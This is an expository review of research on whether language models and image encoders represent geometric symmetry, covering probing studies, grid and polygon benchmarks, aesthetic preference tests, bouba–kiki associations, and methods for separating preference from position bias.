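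The original researchers left open whether co-occurrence in text produced this arrangement. Storan and colleagues searched 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. Embeddings built from these books placed 39 objects on the sphere with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. In their simulations, matching Mistral's similarity of 0.92 would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind.

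This shows that some writing contains enough information to place stars on a sphere. It is weaker evidence about writing in general, because the researchers selected the books for almost the same property they then tested. The second set of harmonics is a less circular test. On it, the books scored 0.39, only just above the 95th percentile of the shuffles, 0.35. A general sample of Wikipedia, 130 times larger than the books, showed no correlation with sky position.

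It is also unclear what role the sphere plays in the models' answers, because no one has altered it to see whether the answers change. The sphere was hardest to decode in gpt-oss-120b, yet that model placed over 70% of the objects within 1° when asked directly for their coordinates. It must have been using other information or working out the positions in a different way.

### Symmetry and next-token training

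The proofs so far concern word embeddings built from counts of word pairs, but language models learn by predicting the next token. Du, He and Su (2026) study a simplified form of next-token training in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*. They ignore everything before the last layer and treat that layer's activations, and the weights that convert them into scores for each token, as numbers that training can set freely within a limit on their total size.

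In an example from Du and colleagues, a prompt gives Saturday as the start of a project, and the next word is the day it will finish. Suppose that this word is "Sunday" 50% of the time, "Monday" 30% and "Tuesday" 20%. If the same percentages apply one, two and three days after every other starting day, the training data has the symmetry of the week. Du and colleagues prove that the best solution then has the same symmetry, a result they call *symmetry transfer*. The scores depend only on the number of days between the start and the answer, and the dot products between the activations form a circulant matrix.

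In another example, people name their favourite colour. If red, green and blue are interchangeable across all the people in the data, their output weights are equally far apart and form an equilateral triangle. The output weights for four interchangeable words would form a regular tetrahedron. The four-word case corresponds to giving neighbours and opposites the same value in the compass example, which makes all three eigenvalues equal.

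Open models, including Mistral-7B, approximately follow both patterns on sets of words and prompts chosen to have these symmetries. This is a reason to expect symmetrical activations in language models as well as in word embeddings, but only in the last layer and for the best solution of a simplified problem. It doesn't guarantee a visible circle, since both versions of the compass table are circulant.

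### Why a symmetrical arrangement is not a concept of symmetry

When a model reads "April", it computes one activation for that word at each layer, which is a single point. The circle appears when a researcher plots the activations for all twelve months together, so its symmetry belongs to the set of activations rather than to any one of them.

The derivations don't require a model to distinguish symmetrical figures from lopsided ones. Word2vec produces a circle of months, although it is only a fixed table of vectors and can't process a description of a shape. ChordBERT's activations approximately follow the rotations and reflections of a twelve-sided polygon, although it was trained only on chords. A large language model's circles of months and weekdays are therefore not evidence that it has learned what makes a polygon symmetrical, though it may well have.

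## Whether models represent the symmetry of a figure

A model's representation of a figure's symmetry would have to show up in its activations for that single figure, unlike a circle of months, which appears across its activations for different months. The model might receive the figure as an image or as text, such as a character grid, a list of coordinates or drawing code.

No published study appears to have probed a language model directly for whether a figure is symmetrical. The closest evidence comes from language models doing related tasks and from image encoders, which convert pictures into activations. An image encoder is not a language model, but vision-language models usually contain one.

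### Shape words, drawn shapes and symmetry

A model can correctly answer that a square is symmetrical without examining one, because people have often written that squares are symmetrical. It only needs a *shape-word feature*, which is active on words such as "square" and "hexagon". The same feature might be enough for a model to say that it likes symmetrical figures. A *drawn-shape feature* would be active when text or an image depicts a square, even if no word names it. A *symmetry feature* would be active for any symmetrical figure, including one with no name, and would become inactive if moving part of the figure broke its symmetry.

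Familiar shapes are poor test items because symmetry is not their only distinctive property. A square, for example, also has a name and is easy to recognise. A better test compares a random blot joined to its mirror image with a copy of that figure in which one piece has been moved. Neither figure has a name or depicts anything, so only a symmetry feature should differ between them.

### Reading a mirrored grid from left to right

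The left grid below has left-right mirror symmetry. The right grid is the same except that one filled cell in the bottom row has moved.

```
#..#     #..#
.##.     .##.
####     ####
.##.     .#.#
```

People can see the difference at a glance, but a language model receives each grid as a sequence of rows separated by line breaks. If every character and line break is one token, the rows occupy positions 1–4, 6–9, 11–14 and 16–19. To check for a left–right mirror, the model has to compare position 1 with 4, 2 with 3, and so on for each row, so matching cells are one or three tokens apart. For a top–bottom mirror, they are 5 or 15 apart. For a half-turn, the eight pairs have eight different distances, from 2 to 18. It is simpler to detect that every row repeats the one above, because each token only has to match the one five places earlier.

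A real tokenizer might merge `####` into a single token but split `.##.` into several, so that cells in the same column are no longer evenly spaced. If each row were a single token, a top–bottom mirror would be easy to check, since the first row's token would match the fourth's and the second's would match the third's. Checking for a left–right mirror would then depend on whether the model had learned which characters each token contains.

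In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activations contain no information about later ones. The two grids are identical up to position 17, so their activations cannot differ before position 18. A probe for symmetry therefore has to use activations from the end of the grid or after it.

A linear probe also can't make the comparisons itself, as Lee and Kondor's experiment with two hidden values showed. If a filled cell is +1 and an empty one is −1, a linear formula for one pair of cells, *a* and *b*, has the form *ua* + *vb* + *c*. Its outputs for the two matching cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, and so do its outputs for the two mismatched cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The formula therefore can't score both matching cases above both mismatched ones.

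The choice of test grids matters too. Only 256 of the 65,536 possible grids of this size have left–right mirror symmetry, so random grids make poor counterexamples because they differ from the symmetrical ones in many other ways. Flipping a single cell of a symmetrical grid is better, but it leaves an odd number of filled cells, while a symmetrical grid always has an even number. Moving one filled cell, as in the example, avoids this clue because both grids have ten filled cells.

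### Polygons given as coordinates

A list of corner coordinates avoids some of these difficulties, because a model can check symmetry by comparing numbers. The benchmark *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 45 language and vision-language models on 2,500 elementary geometry problems. The models had to answer in a fixed format, without writing out their reasoning first. The best model scored about 65% overall, while people scored 74.5% on the multiple-choice questions.

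Two of the 25 tasks concern mirror symmetry. One is to determine whether a polygon, given as a list of its corners, is symmetrical about the *y*-axis. The other is to determine whether two points are mirror images across the line *y* = *x*. The table shows accuracy (%) for language models that received only text. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Polygon about the *y*-axis | Two points across *y* = *x* |
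|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67 | 91 |
| Mistral Small | 59 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52 | 89 |

The Llama models can evidently judge a polygon's symmetry from its coordinates without writing anything down. But models that do well on one task don't necessarily do well on the other. Qwen3 4B was near chance on polygons and scored 89% on points, while Llama-3.1 8B did much better on polygons. This is some evidence against each model having a single general representation of mirror symmetry, although the two tasks do require different operations. Reflection in the *y*-axis changes the sign of the first coordinate, while reflection in *y* = *x* swaps the coordinates.

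Both operations also produce repeated numbers in the text. In a polygon with corners at (−5, 7), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (5, 7), every number occurs twice if minus signs are ignored. If few of the asymmetrical polygons have such repetitions, a model could answer correctly by detecting repeated numbers, without representing the figure.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because an answer in the wrong format counted as an error. The published results probably contain a mistake, since Qwen2.5-7B on text and LLaVA-Mini on images have identical scores in all 13 columns.

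### A maze drawn in characters

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) comes closer to the question because it examines activations. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only language model, a description of a tree-shaped maze with 15 junctions, in which paths kept splitting in two. The prompt then stated which junction the model was at and named the goal. For every possible starting junction, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token specifying that junction. They then compared the activations using cosine similarity.

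Under their notion of symmetry, if a two-by-two grid has the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, the other two corners are equivalent for the task. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from start to goal swaps those corners and also swaps the moves "up" and "right". In the tree, two positions are equivalent if swapping branches can turn one into the other without moving the goal. For example, if the goal is one of the eight end points, the four end points in the other half of the tree are all equivalent.

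The researchers described the same maze in six formats. In one, a diagram made of characters, equivalent junctions had more similar activations than junctions that were merely at the same depth in the tree. This effect was weaker when the format was a list of connections in order from the root, and it disappeared when the list was shuffled. In all six formats, junctions with the same best next move had similar activations.

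The layout of the prompt therefore affects whether a language model's activations reflect the symmetry of a task. But the symmetry of this task is only loosely related to the symmetry of a figure. The diagram is an indented list of which junction leads where, not a picture of the maze, and moving the goal would change which junctions are equivalent without changing the diagram.

Giving equivalent things similar activations is also different from detecting symmetry. A system that gave "b" and "d" identical activations would be ignoring reflection, but this wouldn't help it determine that "A" is its own mirror image and "R" is not. Halvagal and colleagues studied small game-playing networks, which are not language models, and found that one trained to estimate future rewards gave a screen from Pong and its top-bottom mirror image slightly more similar activations than random pairs of screens.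 Another, trained mainly to choose good moves, did not.

In the maze experiment, the researchers tested one language model and measured only similarities. They did not alter the activations, so it remains unknown whether the model uses the equivalence to choose its route.

### Faces and animals in drawing code

There is better evidence that language models have features for drawn shapes. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes experiments on Claude models using drawings made of text characters and drawings written in SVG, a code that lists shapes and their coordinates, with comments and labels removed. One feature was active on the eyes of a face in both formats and on prose about eyes in several languages. An "@" activated it only when the lines above it suggested a head.

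Related features also affected what the model drew. The researchers asked a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without chat training to draw a face in the style of a smiling one. Steering against a "smile" feature produced a frown, and steering half as strongly produced a straight mouth. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary. The researchers did not test for symmetry, and they left open whether there are also features for more abstract properties, such as artistic style.

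The face they used would be a good starting point for such a test. Its centre is at *x* = 50, its eyes are at 35 and 65, and its mouth runs from 30 to 70. Each pair of numbers adds to 100, so the face has a mirror line at *x* = 50. Moving one eye to 75 would break the symmetry but leave a recognisable face. A feature that changed after this edit, and after similar edits to drawings that don't depict anything, would be a candidate for a symmetry feature.

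In another experiment, the researchers took the code for a drawing of a dog and moved the left eye's code ahead of the body's. The eye's coordinates stayed the same, but the eye feature was no longer active on that eye, though it remained active on the other one. A model that compares the two sides of a drawing would have to overcome differences like this, which come from the order of the code.

### What image encoders carry

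Image encoders receive the whole picture at once, so reading order isn't a problem for them. Abdullaeva and colleagues fitted linear probes to CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They used pictures of complete polygons and pictures that showed only the corners as dots. The table gives the accuracy (%) of probes for polygon symmetry, with the encoder left unchanged.

| Probe fitted to | Tested on complete polygons | Tested on dots |
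|---|---|---|
| Complete polygons | 100 | 52 |
| Dots | 41 | 89 |

Probes can clearly decode symmetry from each kind of picture, but they don't transfer between them. A probe that read a general symmetry feature should have worked on both. The perfect score may also come from detecting where the figure is, since a polygon that is symmetrical about the *y*-axis is always centred on it and the asymmetrical polygons may not have been.

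A probe fitted to a different question, whether a triangle fits inside a semicircle, scored 90% on polygon symmetry. That question has nothing to do with mirror lines, so the two sets of pictures probably share some other clue.

For symmetry, Abdullaeva and colleagues seem to claim too much when they conclude that encoders contain geometric information that language models fail to access. When they showed vision-language models complete polygons, Phi-3.5-Vision scored 100% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99%. With dots, the same models scored at chance (52% and 47%).

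The best evidence that any of these systems represents symmetry itself comes from three-dimensional shapes. In *GIQ*, Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues (2025) assembled images of 224 polyhedra, some rendered by computer and others photographed as paper models. They fitted linear probes to several image encoders to detect whether a solid looks the same after a quarter turn about some axis, a fifth of a turn, or reflection through its central point. They trained the probes only on rendered images and tested them on solids not used in training. Probes on the DINOv2 encoder detected quarter-turn symmetry in photographs with up to 93% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

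Testing on new solids and real photographs rules out memorised shapes and many superficial clues. The probe could still be detecting particular faces, because solids with quarter-turn symmetry often have square faces and those with fifth-turn symmetry often have pentagonal ones. A solid such as the triangular cupola, which has square faces but no quarter-turn symmetry, would help test this. However, it is one of the Johnson solids, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues left out of this test because some views of them are ambiguous.

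They asked vision-language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name the solids, but did not probe language models. o3 named all five Platonic solids, such as the cube, but the models did poorly on several less familiar families. This task tests whether a model can match a picture to a shape's name, and a model could fail it while still detecting the symmetry.

An encoder may also carry information about symmetry that a related judgement doesn't use. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 image encoders, using linear probes trained on photographs to separate the main object from the background. People tend to see symmetrical regions as objects, but when the images were divided into four columns, two of them symmetrical, the probes had no clear tendency to label the symmetrical columns as objects. They did strongly favour surrounded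 or convex regions. This result concerns how the encoders separate objects from backgrounds, and a different probe might still decode symmetry from them.

### Sensitivity to regular shapes

Some image encoders, which are not language models, make fewer errors with regular shapes than with irregular ones, as people do. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (Campbell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used a test in which five quadrilaterals differ only in size and orientation and a sixth has one corner out of place. The shape whose activation was farthest from the others counted as the network's choice. DINOv2 and CLIP made fewer errors when the five matching shapes were regular, such as squares. Their errors resembled those of people, while those of ResNet-50, a smaller network, were closer to those of baboons.

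Regularity in this test combines symmetry with right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths, so the result can't be attributed to symmetry alone. Campbell and colleagues also found that activations in all three networks predicted the length of the shortest program that draws a figure, with an R² of about 0.6. A symmetrical figure often needs a shorter program because one half can reuse the instructions for the other. A probe for symmetry would therefore need symmetrical and asymmetrical test figures with programs of similar length.

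A similar test of a vision-language model had a less human-like result. *Decoupling the Components of Geometric Understanding in Vision Language Models* (Kosoy, Dahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on sets of six pictures, five of which shared a property such as symmetry. On most sets, the model chose the intended odd one out less often than adults in the United States, and less often than the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, had in an earlier study. On puzzles about distances and mirror-image forms, its accuracy also varied greatly with the angle of the figures and was lowest when each figure was rotated at random.

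These results concern only the model's choices, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model. The question is also open-ended, since every picture differs from the others in some way. Kosoy and colleagues note that the model may have grouped the pictures by another property.

### Grid puzzles

Current models do very well on puzzles about patterns in grids. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of such puzzles from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

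The usual procedure gives a model each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, so it tests reading figures as text. Suppose a puzzle shows the left half of a mirrored pattern and the model has to supply the right half. A model with a symmetry feature might use it to complete the pattern. But it could also write each row backwards, or calculate that in a grid with *n* columns, column *c* matches column *n* + 1 − *c*. If it can run code, it could call a function that flips the grid. All these methods give the same correct answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

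Models sometimes solve grid puzzles in unintended ways. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models a simpler set of puzzles, called ConceptARC, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When o3 received the grids as text, it was about as accurate as people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by code number and chose the second, which happened to be correct.

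The models' rules also tended to mention cells, rows, columns and numbers, while people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes. People had seen pictures rather than digits, which may account for some of the difference. Stated rules are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the grids matched the rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

Newer models also rely on coordinates and code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how that model, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, played a later series of puzzles in the form of small games. It kept compact notes of object coordinates, the game's rules and its planned moves. When it could run code, it wrote programs to read the board and search for solutions. A model could use these methods to handle a mirrored pattern without any internal feature for symmetry, though it may also have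 one.

Asking models about symmetry directly would remove some of the ambiguity. *SPHINX* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, includes a task where the model has to identify whether an image has a vertical, horizontal or diagonal mirror line, both a vertical and a horizontal one, or none. Software checks the symmetry of each finished image, so the task's items could be useful for fitting probes. The answers alone would not show how the model reached them.

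Poor results on grid puzzles are also inconclusive. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the grids as images and let it run code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. So in some puzzles it recognised the pattern but could not reproduce it.

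## What models say they prefer on tests with shapes

A model's output can favor one of two figures whether or not the model represents their symmetry. In a *geometric preference test*, a researcher gives a model two or more figures, as images or text, and asks it to choose one or rate each. With the mirrored blot described earlier and its altered copy, the researcher could ask at least four different questions.

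| Question | What the answer expresses | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like more? | Liking | No |
| Which is the better design? | A judgement of quality | Only by some standard, such as experts' opinion |
| Which one is a "kiki"? | A match between a word and a shape | Only by comparison with the match most people make |
| Which would most people choose? | A guess about people | Yes, because a survey can check it |

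Someone might like a lopsided vase, consider it badly made and expect most people to choose another one. A model's answers could differ in the same way. But when asked what it likes, a model may instead guess what people like, because its training text contains many statements about what people find beautiful. Asking all four questions about the same figures would help to detect this.

### What people prefer

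A model that guesses what people like should favour symmetry in abstract shapes but not in everything. In *Explicit and Implicit Preference for Symmetry Across Object Categories* (Roccato, Contemori and colleagues, 2024), 100 students rated the beauty of images from 1 to 100. Every image had an original and a perfectly left–right symmetrical version, and each student saw only one version of each image. The table shows how much higher the symmetrical versions scored, in standard deviations of a student's ratings.

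| Images | Symmetrical minus original |
|---|---|
| Smooth abstract shapes | +0.15 |
| Angular abstract shapes | +0.15 |
| Female faces | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Flowers | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Male faces | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Landscapes blurred into patches of colour | −0.18 |
| Landscapes | −0.58 |

The preference for symmetrical shapes was small. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical angular shape would get a higher rating than an original one only about 56% of the time. People might show a stronger preference if they saw both versions side by side, as in most tests of models.

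Roccato and colleagues also measured preference indirectly, by having 49 students sort images and words as quickly as possible using two keys. The students were faster when symmetrical images shared a key with positive words, such as "paradise", than with negative words, such as "poison". This happened with angular shapes, blurred patterns and landscapes, although students in the first experiment had rated symmetrical landscapes much less beautiful.

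Explicit and implicit measures of preference can therefore disagree even in people. The labels on the screen were "symmetry" and "random", so the faster responses may partly reflect how people feel about those words. A language model could likewise represent "symmetry" close to positive words in its activations but say it prefers the original landscape.

Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues (2020), in *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity*, found that people differ greatly in how much symmetry, complexity, curved contours and balance affect what they like. They cite earlier work in which art history students preferred asymmetry more than other students did. The statement "people prefer symmetry" in a model's answer therefore describes an average for certain kinds of image.

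### A test of design faults

The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which dates from 1979, consists of 50 pairs of abstract designs by the German artist Karl Otto Götz. The two designs in a pair are very similar, but one contains deliberate faults, and the test-taker has to judge which is better.

Yao and Qiu gave this test to five small vision-language models (about 2 to 8 billion weights) in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?* (December 2025). Each model judged every pair five times, with a different prompt each time. Every prompt required a clear choice of the better design. One required only that choice and a reason, and another also required a description of both designs. The other three required a description, and each added a comparison of visual harmony, a comparison of aesthetic appeal, or an instruction to use "your sensitivity to aesthetics".

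Of the 1,250 answers, 70 contained no clear choice. The models picked the better design in 49.5% of the other 1,180, whereas adults in the 1979 study scored about 70% and children about 60%. No model averaged more than 54.2%.

The prompt made little difference on average, but some models' scores varied widely.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 8B | 35.7% (describe both) | 63.4% (compare harmony) |
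| Llama-3.1 Nemotron Nano 8B | 38.8% (compare aesthetic appeal) | 65.9% (no description) |

Yao and Qiu suggest that the models respond to surface features of the wording instead of reasoning about the designs. In their statistical analysis, the effect of the prompt depended significantly on the model. However, each score in the table comes from at most 50 answers. If every answer had been a coin toss, the lowest and highest scores across the 25 combinations of model and prompt would typically have been about 36% and 64%. Much of the variation could therefore be noise, and repeating each prompt several times would show how much.

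The overall score is more reliable because it comes from many more answers. It shows that the models could not identify the designs that the test counts as better. These models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which might score higher.

The test measures whether someone notices faults of any kind, including badly drawn lines and poorly placed elements. A score near 50% therefore doesn't show that a model has no preferences or is indifferent to symmetry. A model that always picked the more symmetrical design would score exactly 50% if the faults reduced symmetry in half of the pairs and increased it in the other half.

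The answer key, which eight painters and graphic artists set by unanimous choice, is also open to dispute. Corradi and colleagues object that beauty is part of people's experience of objects, so experts can't determine it from the objects alone, and that artistic standards change over time. They add that the test has low internal consistency, meaning that its items don't reliably measure the same thing, and that intelligence and personality partly explain people's scores. Other psychologists have proposed a 25-item version with better consistency, but Corradi and colleagues argue that even this version only measures how well people distinguish figures according to one idea of harmony.

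They propose defining *aesthetic sensitivity* instead as how much a given feature affects someone's liking, which requires no answer key. If a model gives symmetrical figures an average rating of 72 and matched asymmetrical ones 60, its sensitivity to symmetry is 12 points. A model with the ratings reversed would be just as sensitive, and one that rated both groups at 66 would not be sensitive at all. This definition suits language models well because it doesn't assume that they should share human taste.

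### Separating preference from position

A model may also choose a figure because of its position. Yao and Qiu don't describe swapping the left and right designs to check for this, so a model that always answered "left" would have been scored correct whenever the better design was on the left.

The order of the figures can affect which one a model picks. In an invented example, a model picks the symmetrical figure 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second.

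| Order | Picks the symmetrical figure | Picks the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical figure first | 70% | 70% |
| Symmetrical figure second | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 55% | 65% |

Averaged over both orders, the model chooses the symmetrical figure 55% of the time and the first option 65% of the time. A researcher who always put the symmetrical figure first would therefore report a strong preference for symmetry, and one who always put it second would report a preference for asymmetry.

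The two effects can be separated with a little algebra. Let *s* be the effect of symmetry and *p* the effect of coming first, both in percentage points. Then

50 + *s* + *p* = 70
50 + *s* − *p* = 40

so *s* = 5 and *p* = 15. Position affects this model's choices three times as much as symmetry does.

Even these averages don't show whether the model has stable preferences. It might always pick the first option in 30% of the pairs, the symmetrical figure in 40%, and the asymmetrical one in 30%. That would produce the percentages in the table, and the model would pick the same figure in both orders for 70% of the pairs. Or it might choose at random every time, with a 70% chance of picking the symmetrical figure when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, for every pair. It would then pick the same figure in both orders only 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). A study should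 therefore show each pair in both orders and report how often the model picks the same figure both times.

The question's wording needs a similar check. If a model picks one figure as the more beautiful, it should pick the other when asked which is less beautiful. A model that picks the same figure both times is probably responding to something other than beauty.

### Round and spiky words

In a well-known matching test, people see a round figure and a spiky figure and decide which is "bouba" and which is "kiki". About 95% call the spiky one "kiki". The words have no dictionary meaning, so the test is useful for studying associations with shapes, but it doesn't measure which figure people like. Because many texts discuss these two words, researchers also test models with newly invented ones.

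Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, reported strong evidence for the effect in CLIP, the encoder that matches pictures with captions, and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They invented 648 words, half using letters whose sounds people associate with spikiness, such as "kitaki", and half using letters whose sounds suggest roundness, such as "bodubo".

They then found a direction in CLIP's embeddings that separated ten adjectives like "jagged" from ten like "plump", and measured how far each invented word lay along it. A spiky-sounding word scored higher than a round-sounding one 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the words and gave those images to CLIP, and the corresponding figure was 74%. People who saw the generated images matched them to the right word 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba",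 but only 55% for other invented words.

Later studies used tests closer to the human experiment and got different results. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, tested CLIP, GPT-4o and two other models. They used pictures from earlier experiments with people and made new ones by joining random points with curves or straight lines. They found no conclusive evidence for the effect, and results varied by model.

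The following year, the same researchers examined two versions of CLIP more closely in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025). They counted a pair of pictures as correct only if the model gave the round one a round-sounding label and the spiky one a spiky-sounding label. The models succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives but were mostly at chance with invented words. They tended to choose the same few labels for every picture.

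In another test, the researchers put a round and a spiky figure side by side and measured which half of the image contributed more to CLIP's match with a word. Neither version of CLIP reliably beat chance on "bouba" and "kiki". 77.0% of one version's predictions and 73.5% of the other's were consistent regardless of which side the target figure was on.

The studies probably disagree because they measured different things. The 2023 test of CLIP compared invented words with adjectives, without pictures. English words for round things may share certain letters, and a text encoder could learn this from spelling and meaning alone. The later tests required models to link an invented word to a picture. Stable Diffusion did produce pictures, but from encoded text, so a word that the encoder places near "plump" may well lead to a plump object.

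Evidence from Japanese supports this explanation. In a replication discussed by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, Iida and Funakura (2024) used the 2023 method on Japanese models and did not find the expected effect. Yet in an earlier study of speakers of 25 languages, Japanese speakers showed the strongest effect. The sound "p" usually goes with spiky shapes, but Japanese has many words like "pocha-pocha" (chubby) that link it with roundness. The models may have learned these words rather than the association people make between sounds and shapes.

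Written words might also be a poor test of an effect that involves sound. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) tested models that accept audio, using scales of meaning, and reported human-like associations with speech sounds. But *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), which included pictures, found that open-weight speech models failed specifically at matching spoken words to shapes.

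### Predicting people's associations from text

Language models can predict some of these associations without seeing a shape. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to rate 8,714 invented words on nine scales, including round to spiky, small to large and unpleasant to pleasant. The words came in pairs that differed in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", so comparing their ratings showed the effect of each letter.

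Zhao then asked English speakers questions such as which of two words sounded bigger. Their answers matched the models' predictions 85.3% of the time on 54 word pairs, but that figure is inflated because the pairs were selected for strong, consistent differences in the models' ratings. In a larger experiment that covered all 220 possible letter contrasts with randomly drawn words, agreement fell to 65.7%, though it was still above chance on every scale except temperature.

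The combined ratings of the three models matched people's choices on 80.8% of the 440 word pairs in the larger experiment, but Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, matched those choices on only 65.8%, and OLMo 2 13B on only 56.1%. OLMo's ratings were also so unstable that those from one half of the words barely correlated with those from the other half.

These results show that some models can predict how people associate letters with qualities such as roundness, but not that the models have such associations themselves. A model could give the same ratings by recalling that people link "m" and "l" with roundness. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue about CLIP that learning about an association from data is different from having it. Zhao used the models to select material for the human experiments and did not examine the models' internal activity.

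### Elegant jars and luxurious bookshelves

Designers increasingly use vision-language models to adjust shapes with words such as "more elegant". In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether six of these models, including CLIP, rank objects in the same order by affective qualities, which are the impressions an object makes on people, such as elegance or luxury.

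The researchers took 4,950 three-dimensional objects from ten categories, including chairs, jars and cars. They rendered each object in plain grey, without texture, from eight viewpoints and averaged the resulting embeddings. They subtracted the text embedding of "messy" from that of "elegant" to get a direction for elegance, then scored each object by its position along this direction and compared the models' rankings.

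The average rank correlation between two models was 0.36 for affective adjectives, 0.44 for geometric ones, such as "tall" and "short", and 0.14 for unrelated ones, such as "loud" and "quiet". This means two models would put two random objects in the same order about 62% of the time for affective adjectives, 65% for geometric ones and 55% for unrelated ones.

The correlation varied widely by category and adjective pair. Across the three adjective pairs used for every category, it ranged from 0.21 for bookshelves to 0.51 for jars. It reached 0.53 for "minimalist" against "ornate", but for "natural" against "artificial" it was no higher than for the unrelated pairs. Models agreed more when an adjective described a way the objects in a category differed, as measured by the models' embeddings.

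The form of the text also mattered.

| Text used for a direction | Geometric | Affective | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "elegant" minus "messy" | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| "elegant" alone | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| The same pair in phrases such as "a messy chair" | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

With a single adjective, models agreed almost as much about unrelated qualities as about affective ones, so the correlation of 0.27 isn't good evidence of shared taste. Phrases increased agreement by a similar amount for all three groups, so the higher correlation of 0.44 doesn't mean that the models agreed more about elegance in particular.

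Even where the models agree with each other, people may not agree with them. The researchers collected no human ratings, and they acknowledge that the models may share training data and biases. The audit measured embeddings and did not ask the models to choose, so it provides evidence about what information can be decoded from the embeddings, not about stated preferences. Its directions come from adjectives, whereas a preference vector has to predict a model's own choices.

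None of the adjective pairs concerned symmetry. A researcher could easily add "symmetrical" and "lopsided" and check whether an object's score changes when one of its parts moves. A correlation between that score and the elegance score would suggest that the models associate symmetry with elegance, but it would not show that they like either.

### An elegant wrong answer

A model can also bring up beauty when the question doesn't mention it. Rabdology's *The Three-Cylinders Problem*, a 2026 blog post on mathematical reasoning, describes a puzzle in which three cylinders of height 2 and equal radius must fit inside a cube with sides of length 2 without intersecting. Each cylinder must be aligned with one of the cube's axes. The goal is to find the largest possible radius.

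If the cylinders point in three different directions, each one touches the other two and the largest possible radius is 0.5. If all three are parallel, the puzzle becomes one of fitting three equal circles into a square, and the radius can be slightly larger:

(√6 − √2) / (1 + √6 − √2) ≈ 0.5087

The puzzle allows parallel cylinders, so this is the correct answer. Three of the four leading models that Rabdology tested got it wrong. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found this radius by running code and identified it as the larger one. It then argued at length for the perpendicular arrangement, calling it "incredibly beautiful" and writing that "the symmetry of the system is proving its elegance", and answered 0.5.

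Rabdology concludes that Gemini rejected the correct answer for aesthetic reasons. But Gemini also called the perpendicular arrangement "the most likely interpretation" and "the intended solution", so it may have been guessing what the puzzle's author wanted. Puzzles often have neat answers, so beauty is a reasonable clue to the author's intention. The arrangement Gemini rejected is also symmetrical, with a mirror plane through a diagonal of the cube's base. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what determined its answer.

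Stating in the puzzle that the cylinders may all be parallel would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that had been guessing the author's intention should then switch to 0.5087. If a model still answered 0.5 after finding the larger radius, that would be better evidence of a preference for elegance.

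## Tracing a stated preference to an internal representation

A model has a stable stated preference for a symmetrical grid if it picks that grid over an altered copy in both orders and under several wordings. The further claim that it prefers the grid *because* it represents the grid as symmetrical depends on what happens inside the model between reading the grids and answering. This claim is true only if all five of these premises are true.

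| Premise | Test | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The activations encode the figure's symmetry | Fit a probe to unnamed figures and copies with one part moved | The probe may detect something that accompanies symmetry, such as simplicity |
| The activations encode an evaluation of the figure | Find a direction that predicts choices and shifts when the preference shifts | The direction may describe the things the model tends to choose, or register agreement |
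| The symmetry affects the evaluation | Change the symmetry information and measure the evaluation | The edit may also change other features that the evaluation depends on |
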